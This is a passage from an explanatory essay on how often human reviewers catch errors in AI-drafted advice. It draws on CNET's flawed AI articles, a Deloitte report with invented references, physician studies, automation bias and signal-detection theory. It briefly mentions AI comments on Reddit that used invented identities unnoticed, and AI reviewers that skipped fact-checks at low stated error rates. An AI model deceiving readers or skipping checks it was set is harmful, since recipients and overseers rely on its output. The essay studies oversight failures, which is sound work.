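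CNET then audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them (53%). Connie Guglielmo, its editor-in-chief at the time, wrote that only a small number had needed substantial correction. The rest had lesser faults, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. Some articles also had phrases too close to other people's work. She explained that either an editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had failed to flag them. CNET paused the project until it was confident that the tool and its editing process would prevent such errors.

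The explanation for the Reddit comments doesn't fit CNET's errors. No sensible fact-checking rule would allow confusing interest with a balance, and CNET didn't defend the mistakes. The editors either missed these errors or introduced some of them while expanding the drafts.

CNET rechecked every article, so its figures are more informative than those from most public failures. We can use them to calculate the highest share of bad drafts its editors could have caught, assuming that every fault was already in the draft and that a bad draft counts as caught only if the editors removed all its faults. Of the 77 articles, 41 still had faults when published, so the editors missed those 41 bad drafts. They caught none if the other 36 drafts had no faults, and 36 out of 77 if all 36 were bad, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 47%.

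This ceiling is less damning than it looks because a vague phrase counts the same as a false claim about loans. An editor who fixed nine errors in a draft but left one misspelled company name would count as having failed. The ceiling for serious errors alone is much higher, but nobody outside CNET can tell how close the editors came to it without the original drafts.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

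In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report assessed the rules and software the government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. It advised officials rather than the public, but those officials might have relied on it to change how a welfare system treats people.

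Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works cited in the report did not exist. One was a book attributed to a law professor at his university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was far from the professor's field. The report also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

The department posted a corrected version in October. It had 127 references instead of 141, omitted the quotation, and added a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references had been wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, and the department said the substance of the review was unchanged. Deloitte did not publicly blame the tool for the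 errors, although language models are well known to invent references.

Deloitte also did not publicly explain who had checked the references or how. This case is therefore the weakest of the three as evidence about review, because there may have been no review at all. If somebody did read the references, they can't have looked them up. An invented reference has an author, a title and a date like any other, so careful reading is not enough to detect it. Searching for all 141 works at two minutes each would have taken less than five hours, which is little time for a report at this price.

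The department also had the report before publishing it and didn't notice the errors. Rudge found them because he knew the literature. Few readers of a long report on welfare compliance could recognise that a book attributed to one particular professor was implausible, so his discovery is poor evidence that outsiders will usually find such errors.

### Why known failures don't give a catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many bad drafts reviewers stopped and how many they missed. The public sees only some of the bad drafts that reviewers missed. When a reviewer deletes a false claim about loans, no reader complains, no journalist writes about it, and the operator has no reason to announce it.

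Two imaginary operators show how much this matters:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 100 | 10 |
| Blocked or corrected | 95 | 5 |
| Delivered | 5 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 50% |

If outsiders discover all five failures at each operator, they still can't tell from the failures alone that A's reviewers are far better. B had no more failures than A because its better model gave its reviewers fewer bad drafts to catch.

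Outsiders don't discover every failure, either. The Zurich researchers wrote that no forum user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments, and the moderators learned of the experiment only because the team told them. CNET's errors came to light because journalists were already interested in its use of AI, and Deloitte's because of one specialist. Such readers are much less likely to see a wrong answer in a private message to a patient.

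Lists of known incidents leave out the errors that reviewers blocked, which makes review look worse than it is, and the failures that nobody discovered, which makes it look better. Nobody knows how many there are of either, so adding more scandals to the list would not produce a better estimate of how well review works. These lists also favour cases with a famous company, a large fee or a shocking detail. A slightly wrong dose that passes review may do more harm than a fake book title and never appear in the news.

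## How many errors do expert reviewers catch?

In one of the few direct tests, primary care physicians caught about a third of the faulty drafts that a language model had prepared for them. Biro and colleagues reported the test in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). A patient portal is a secure website or app through which patients write to their clinic. The researchers knew beforehand which drafts were wrong, so they could calculate a catch rate, which isn't possible for the public failures at CNET and Deloitte.

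### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

The researchers recruited 20 practising physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 patient messages that came with AI drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" the replies to imaginary patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults in the four bad drafts:

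- A typo in the name of a medication. Some drug names differ by only a few letters, so a small slip can point to a different medicine.
- Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. A clot can travel to the lungs and kill.
- A reply about stomach viruses to a message describing textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child. In this complication of diabetes, a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. It often causes vomiting, as a stomach virus does, but without prompt treatment it can be fatal.

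On average, physicians missed the errors in two thirds of these four drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. By epocrates' count, only five to seven of the 20 physicians dealt adequately with each error. Five noticed that one draft had missed ketoacidosis. Primary care physicians learn its signs in training, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. They did little better with the typo, which takes close reading rather than clinical judgement to catch.

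Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four drafts. That physician may be an unusually careful reader, but could also have been lucky. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four.

Some physicians edited a draft but still missed its error. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. Someone who checked only whether the physicians had made edits would have mistaken them for careful reviewers.

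In a survey after the task, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload. But 19 of the 20 had sent at least one draft with an error in it, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. If an operator asks reviewers whether drafts are safe, they are likely to say yes regardless of how many errors they catch.

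### How far the result carries

Twenty physicians is a small sample. If five out of 20 catch an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. Four errors is an even smaller sample, and a different four might have produced a noticeably higher or lower average.

The simulation could have biased the result in either direction. No real patient could come to harm, which may have made the physicians less careful. They also had no history with these patients, whereas a family doctor might remember that a child had been losing weight. But physicians at work are often tired when they answer messages after a full day of appointments.

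Errors were also unusually common, appearing in four of the 18 drafts (22%). Even so, Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians became less attentive because most of the drafts were fine. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. If attention weakens further as errors become rarer, physicians reviewing a better model's drafts would catch less than a third of the errors.

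The figure may not apply to advice about debt, food or home repairs. These physicians were experts reviewing text in their own field, and many reviewers of other advice know much less about the subject. But a researcher who screens 40 texts before a study can spend an hour on each and look everything up. The study shows that expertise alone doesn't guarantee a high catch rate, so operators in other fields shouldn't assume their reviewers catch most errors without testing them.

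### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In a working clinic, nobody knows beforehand which AI drafts are wrong, so researchers tend to count how often clinicians use them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) did this with audit logs, which automatically record what staff do in a patient-record system. From October 2023 to August 2024, 75 professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the prompt, the model's standing instructions, raised the share of drafts used from 12% to 20%.

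That percentage presumably refers to answered messages, since 80% of all messages got no reply. The software wrote drafts for the unanswered messages too, which gave staff more to read. Physicians preferred short drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Replies went out 6.76% faster. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the gain at about 20 seconds a message but cautions that reviewing drafts may cancel it.

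Other clinics have had similar experiences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. Staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. This is far below the 35–45% of physicians who sent each bad draft unedited in the simulation, so the simulation may exaggerate how readily clinicians do this.

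Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied the same problem at Dartmouth with a much larger collection of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. About 144,000 of these were training data, and the researchers tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. They estimated the editing work by comparing each draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message, without observing anyone edit.

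To compare the draft with the clinician's reply, software splits the reply into sentences, and a model searches the draft for matching content. Any sentence without a match counts as text the clinician would have to add, and the unmatched parts of the draft count as text to delete.

On 300 real patient messages, drafts from three small models without special training covered an average of 26% of what the clinicians wrote. Only 7% of the draft text matched anything in the clinicians' replies, so a clinician who wanted to end up with their own reply would have had to delete the other 93%. But the method counts every difference as an edit, and two good doctors can answer the same message differently. These figures therefore measure how much the drafts differed from the clinicians' replies, not how many errors they contained.

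Some mismatches do matter for safety. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and felt constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The models were particularly weak at asking such questions.

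Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. The team left measuring actual editing time to future work.

### Why low use and heavy editing are weak evidence of safety

Clinicians throw away most drafts and rewrite much of the rest, but these figures don't measure vigilance, because clinicians may reject a draft for being too long, too gushing or slower to fix than to replace.

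Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 drafts, 20 of them dangerous, and its clinicians use 200. If they choose by length and tone and never notice the danger, they will use about four of the dangerous drafts. The other 16 do no harm, but only because the clinicians happened to discard them. Suppose a new prompt then makes the drafts shorter and warmer but no safer, and use doubles to 400. About eight dangerous drafts now get through, although the clinicians are as attentive as before. An operator could easily mistake this for progress, because higher use usually counts as success.

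A reviewer who discards an AI draft may still repeat its mistake. For example, a physician who has just read a draft that wrongly says a child probably has a stomach virus may write a new reply that says the same thing, and the audit log would record the draft as unused.

Editing has a similar weakness as a measure. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in real pilots almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them. Researchers commonly measure these edits by edit distance, the amount of text that changes between the draft and the final message. Correcting "hydralazine", a blood-pressure drug, to "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, changes only three letters, while rewriting a cheerful opening paragraph changes hundreds and may make no difference to the patient's health.

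Hu and colleagues mostly tabulate use, length, reading and writing time, perceived workload, empathy, and experts' ratings of the drafts. Operators can learn a good deal about convenience and tone from these outcomes. In many of the studies, experts also judged whether the drafts were accurate or complete, which helps to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. But experts who know they are grading a draft are in a different position from clinicians trying to clear an inbox.

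Of the 23 studies, one by Chen and colleagues comes closer to measuring danger. They wrote 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients and had six radiation oncologists assess GPT-4's draft replies, about 7% of which posed a risk of severe harm or death. Multiplying that 7% by the two-thirds miss rate from Biro and colleagues would not give a sound estimate of how many dangerous replies reach patients, because the two studies used different kinds of message and different definitions of a bad draft. The calculation would also ignore the drafts that clinicians discard. A credible estimate would need data from a single clinic on how many drafts are dangerous and how many of those clinicians catch.

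### When finding mistakes is the whole job

Clinicians answering messages have to do more than look for errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied people whose only task was to judge whether text was accurate, and these reviewers still missed most of the errors.

Two researchers at the University of Southern California collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They had instructed the model to insert an error in 140 of them. The first reviewers were eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole, then went through it section by section. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, also checked the sections that contained factual claims.

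The researchers then selected 834 sections for a further check, nearly all because the reviewers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. General practitioners and professional fact-checkers read the earlier comments and separately judged whether each section contained an error. The table shows the share of confirmed errors that each kind of reviewer had found, based first on the doctors' judgments and then on the fact-checkers'.

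| Reviewer | Errors confirmed by doctors | Errors confirmed by fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| All first reviewers, individually | 21% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| Medical students and other trainees | 22% | 23% |
| Medical experts | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5, typical later run | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, typical run | 59% | 65% |

The medical experts' low score is surprising, but the groups read different sections, which the researchers hadn't assigned at random. The students and AI researchers also had to find at least one source for each answer, while the experts could rely on what they already knew. Looking things up may have mattered more than expertise, but the study can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't show that training makes people worse reviewers.

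The 20% figure probably understates the first reviewers' performance. Their instructions didn't require them to verify references, and their definition of an error didn't include missing information. The people who made the final rulings sometimes counted both faulty references and missing information as errors. They may also have accepted a persuasive comment that was wrong. Even so, trivial faults don't explain the whole gap. In 35% of their initial judgements, the doctors found an error serious enough to hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

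GPT-5's original score is biased in its favour. The researchers sent 389 sections for a ruling only because GPT-5 had flagged them, so the list of confirmed errors includes many that it found. An error that neither the first reviewers nor GPT-5 found is usually missing from the list. The later runs and the Gemini runs didn't add sections for a ruling, and they still found far more errors than individual people did. GPT-5 also missed errors that people caught, which is a good reason to use it alongside human reviewers.

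Once doctors or fact-checkers had ruled on the sections where the first reviewers disagreed, 90% of GPT-5's warnings were correct. Measured against only the sections where all the first reviewers agreed, the figure was 2%. Most of the apparent false alarms were errors that the reviewers had missed. An operator that tests a checking tool against its existing reviewers' verdicts may therefore reject a tool that is more accurate than those reviewers.

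Reviewers also seem to miss errors when they read an answer as a whole. Most of the longer answers that first reviewers rated fully accurate had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half of their sections. This is a concern for any review that ends in a single decision to approve or block, because an answer can contain one bad paragraph among many good ones.

Cecil and Freedman checked whether their own reviewers were unusually poor by applying the method to MedExpert, an existing collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which clinicians had already marked errors. GPT-5 flagged 65 more sections in the sample, and doctors confirmed an error in 51 of them. Some were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus. Another error, about how much bleeding is normal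 after that test, could lead a woman to ignore a warning sign. The original clinicians had been looking mainly for clinical harm, so not all 51 were oversights.

Even the final rulings were uncertain. When two doctors ruled on the same section, they disagreed in 22 of 114 cases (19%), and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed in 66 of 203 (33%). Disagreement would probably be less common in ordinary text, since these sections were already in dispute. Still, a catch rate depends partly on who decides what counts as an error. In 12% of their judgements, the doctors said they couldn't tell without further research, which few busy reviewers have time to do.

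### Detecting what an answer leaves out

Two of the four bad drafts in the physician study were dangerous mainly because of what they left out, like the spyware advice that lacked a warning. Ballon's *AI Gives Medical Advice Every Day. Who's Checking Whether It's Safe?* describes a second study, on omissions, from the same University of Southern California project.

Medical experts read answers to real patients' questions and marked important information that was missing. The researchers then tested three automatic methods for finding these gaps. The best method caught more than 90% of the real omissions in one set of tests but raised many false alarms, so the researchers consider it suitable for flagging answers for experts to review, but not for replacing their judgement.

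A tool can catch more than 90% of errors simply by flagging nearly everything. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) had three language models look for incomplete answers in MedExpert and in HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, the models had to pass 90–92% of all answers to a clinician, which is about as many as random selection would require.

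The researchers also measured how well each model ranked the answers, using AUC, the chance that a model gives a worse score to a randomly chosen incomplete answer than to a randomly chosen complete one. Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. Newer models may do better. The contrast with GPT-5's results on factual errors is still striking, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove that omissions are the cause.

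Agreement between a model and a clinician can also mislead. When both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one pregnancy example, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A reviewer who sees only the model's verdict may add one missing warning and send the answer without the other.

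A count of omissions also depends on how many clinicians have to confirm each one. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that picks out the most important sentences in a patient's hospital record and checks whether an AI-written summary covers them. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, the software found an average of 5.64 omissions per summary and a method that relied on a language model throughout found 3.32, counting any omission that at least one clinician confirmed. Requiring every clinician to agree would lower these averages or leave them unchanged, so an operator has to choose a standard before it can calculate what share of omissions its reviewers catch.

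## Why do careful reviewers miss errors?

Psychologists have studied several reasons why even experts, such as the physicians who missed ketoacidosis, overlook errors. People defer to machines, stick to the first answer they read, miss things that are rare, and let their minds wander. In some experiments, people read text, as a reviewer does. Others used visual search, in which people look for a target in an image, such as a tumour in a mammogram, and those results apply less directly to reviewing advice.

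### Automation bias

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the rest.

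Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group given correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages cover all six cases, although only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 percentage points and the rate of correct diagnoses by about 29.

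About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers have to read the AI's draft, so flawed advice could affect them more. But these physicians were trying to reach a diagnosis, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show that physicians would have done better without AI.

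An experiment with images found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Reviewers may face a similar situation when a bad draft follows a long run of good ones.

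People don't accept everything a machine suggests, though. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer written questions, then showed them an answer from an AI system called CORA, with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, a physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one:

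- If none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%).
- If at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35%).

The researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible in other ways. Still, the physicians had read the sources and misjudged what they showed. A reviewer who only glances at a draft's references would presumably do no better.

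### Anchoring and fluent text

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement deferred to it more, especially if it came with an explanation.

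Reviewers nearly always see the AI's draft before they have thought about the case themselves. A physician who thinks about a vomiting child before opening the draft might list several possible causes, including ketoacidosis. One who starts with a draft about stomach viruses is more likely to ask whether it gives good advice about stomach viruses.

Seeing the AI's answer first doesn't necessarily lower average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. This result is compatible with anchoring on the AI's answer, because copying an AI that is usually right raises the average even if people also copy its mistakes. A reviewer's job is to catch those mistakes, so average accuracy is the wrong measure of their work.

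Fluent explanations can also mislead reviewers, mostly those who don't know the subject. In Xu's experiment, the AI's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. An operator that has generalists review advice on tax or medication should therefore expect results closer to the laypeople's.

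A language model writes wrong advice as smoothly as right advice, so reviewers also can no longer rely on clumsy wording to alert them to possible errors. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, are a useful comparison because people have to spot them by reading. According to *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?*, people were worst at detecting the ones that most resembled ordinary emails.

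### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated this in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays, and 30% when targets appeared in 1% of displays.

Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, where only about 1% of the mammograms then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found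 by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

Prevalence differed between the two settings, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. One would expect them to take more care with patients they believed to be real, yet they missed more of those patients' cancers.

People can also miss a rare kind of target while finding more common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who often corrects a cold tone or a missing greeting could still overlook the one draft in a thousand with a dangerous dose.

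There is much less evidence from reading. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. This is the closest experiment to reviewing drafts, but at that rate each person saw only about three attacks. Studies with realistic rates are hard to run because participants would have to read many more emails. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* gives this reason for using equal numbers of good and bad emails. If 0.2% of drafts were bad, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 to see 20 bad ones.

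Rarity sometimes has the opposite effect and makes people flag more cases. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students whether each of 240 short statements described mental illness. For about half of the students, the share of clear cases fell during the session from a third to about 4%, and they began to count more of the other statements as illness. The effect was small and only just statistically significant. In earlier experiments by Levari and colleagues, people judged more borderline research proposals unethical as clearly unethical ones became rarer. Judging whether a draft is harmful is a similar task, so reviewers with a vague rule may start to block harmless drafts when they see fewer harmful ones.

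Feedback seems to determine how people respond when the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals classify images of blood cells as normal or cancerous, while the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous. Without feedback, neither the novices nor the professionals changed significantly.

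Knowing beforehand that errors are rare can lead people to miss them, even without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from students who knew that only 10% of the cells they saw were cancerous. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, with no feedback during the main task. Reviewers seldom get feedback on each draft, but they usually know that bad drafts are rare. They are therefore more likely to miss too many clearly defined faults, such as a wrong dose, than to block too many drafts for them.

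### Attention over long sessions

Boredom may explain much of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets. The measure depends on people noticing and admitting that their minds had wandered, and the search task was duller than reading most correspondence.

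Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert while waiting for something to happen, is older but harder to apply. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments watch for signals that soon vanish, while experts who screen images can look at each one for as long as they like. A draft also stays on the screen, so reviewers whose minds wander can reread the paragraph if they notice the lapse.

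A long session doesn't have to produce many misses. The radiologists who missed only 12% of the cancers in the laboratory read 100 mammograms in about three hours, though half of those mammograms showed cancer. Three hours of nearly flawless drafts could strain attention more, but these experiments can't show how fast a reader's catch rate would fall.

### Signal detection theory

A reviewer can miss a bad draft because it seems no different from a good one, or because it seems suspicious but not enough to block. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

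The theory treats each draft as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is bad. Bad drafts give more on average, but some good drafts look worse than some bad ones. Emails show the same pattern. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), each extra suspicious feature raised the odds that people would recognise a phishing email by about 46%, but lowered the odds that they would correctly accept a legitimate one by about 32%. Because of this overlap, a reviewer can catch more bad drafts only by blocking more good ones or by getting better at telling the two apart.

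Lyu and colleagues use the standard measures. The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the ability to tell the two kinds apart. The second, the criterion c, is how reluctant someone is to raise an alarm:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the z values are 0.52 and −1.64 respectively, so d′ is about 2.17 and c is about 0.56. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the reviewer tends to approve.

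In the blood cell experiments, rarity combined with feedback changed c but not d′. The participants could distinguish the cells as well as before, but wanted more evidence before they called one cancerous. In the mammogram study, both measures seem to have changed. The false alarm rates were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, which puts d′ at about 1.8 and 1.4, while c rises from −0.28 to 0.16. The radiologists in the clinic seem to have been more reluctant to raise an alarm and somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. These figures are rough because they pool the results of different radiologists.

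Some reluctance is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. The strength of the evidence can be expressed as a ratio: how many times more likely the reviewer would be to see this evidence in a bad draft than in an acceptable one. The reviewer should block the draft if that ratio exceeds

threshold = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

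where p is prevalence. If a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold at 2% prevalence is 49 × 1/49, or 1. The reviewer should block any draft whose evidence points even slightly towards harm. At 0.2% prevalence the threshold is 499 × 1/49, or about 10, so the same evidence is no longer enough.

The table shows how this affects a reviewer with a d′ of 2.17, assuming 10,000 drafts in each case and evidence that follows two bell curves of equal width.

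| | 2% prevalence | 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 1 | about 10 |
| Catch rate | 86% | 51% |
| False alarm rate | 14% | 1.6% |
| Bad drafts delivered | 28 of 200 | 10 of 20 |
| Acceptable drafts blocked | about 1,360 | about 156 |

The catch rate falls from 86% to 51%, although the reviewer is just as skilled and attentive as before. Recipients still get fewer bad drafts in total, 10 instead of 28, because the model produces so few. If the reviewer kept the old threshold, they would let through only about three bad drafts but block almost 1,400 good ones. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 49, the weighted total of errors would be about 1,520 instead of 640.

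To raise the catch rate, an operator has to accept more false alarms or help reviewers tell good drafts from bad. Asking reviewers to take more care isn't enough on its own. The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss could kill someone and is 499 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 0.2% prevalence goes back to 1. Reviewers may weigh these errors differently from the operator, because they have to write the replacement for a blocked draft themselves, while the recipient suffers most of the harm from a miss.

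Reviewers may also miss errors because they decide that checking a draft is not worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers, so its results are not direct evidence about people. Under the instructions given to Claude Sonnet 5.5, looking up a fact took 3 minutes and an undetected error wasted 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if the stated error rate exceeded 4.5%. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing. At a stated rate of 2%, three quarters checked nothing. In one part of the study, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure also corrected the figure, so the errors that got through were ones the reviewers had not looked up.

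### Do expertise, training or accountability help?

The evidence is strongest for expertise. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for the inexperienced ones. But the very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right. In Xu's study, experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than medical students did. The professionals who classified blood cells also changed their criterion less than the novices did, but those who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year changed it about as much as those who examined fewer than 500. Each of these two groups had only nine people, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

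Experts may also distrust machines too much. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, meaning that people tended to override a machine's advice even after learning that it was more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. This doesn't cancel out automation bias, because a reviewer who distrusts every draft flags more of them (a lower criterion) without getting better at telling good advice from bad (a higher d′), and so will rewrite both.

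The evidence that training helps is weak so far. Twenty hours of training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan, although the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. Showing people how the AI reached its answer isn't a dependable substitute. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

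Accountability seems to make people more careful without fixing their tendency to miss rare errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which filming searchers improved detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Forcing people to wait before they answered didn't eliminate this gap either. Incentives are more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward made the gap smaller, and there is similar evidence for intrinsic motivation, or caring about the task for its own sake. All of these experiments used visual search, where looking longer or harder can be enough to find the target. Rereading a draft may not help a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that reheating fails to destroy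 the toxin in old rice could approve advice that gets this wrong, even after many readings and with a manager watching.

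## Which harms cannot be seen in a single piece of advice?

Even a reviewer who knew every relevant fact and never lost concentration would approve some harmful advice, because the harm may depend on things that are not in the text, such as who receives the advice, what the model tells other people, what came earlier in the conversation or what happens afterwards. By contrast, a reviewer with the right knowledge or a stricter rule could have caught the omissions in health answers and the invented identities on Reddit by reading the drafts.

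### Advice that is unsafe for one person

Suppose someone asks how to eat less salt, and the AI's draft answer suggests a salt substitute. This is good advice for most people, but many substitutes contain potassium chloride, which can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. Damaged kidneys may not clear the extra potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. A careful reviewer could add a warning about kidney disease, but no answer has room for a warning about every illness, debt or family situation a recipient might have.

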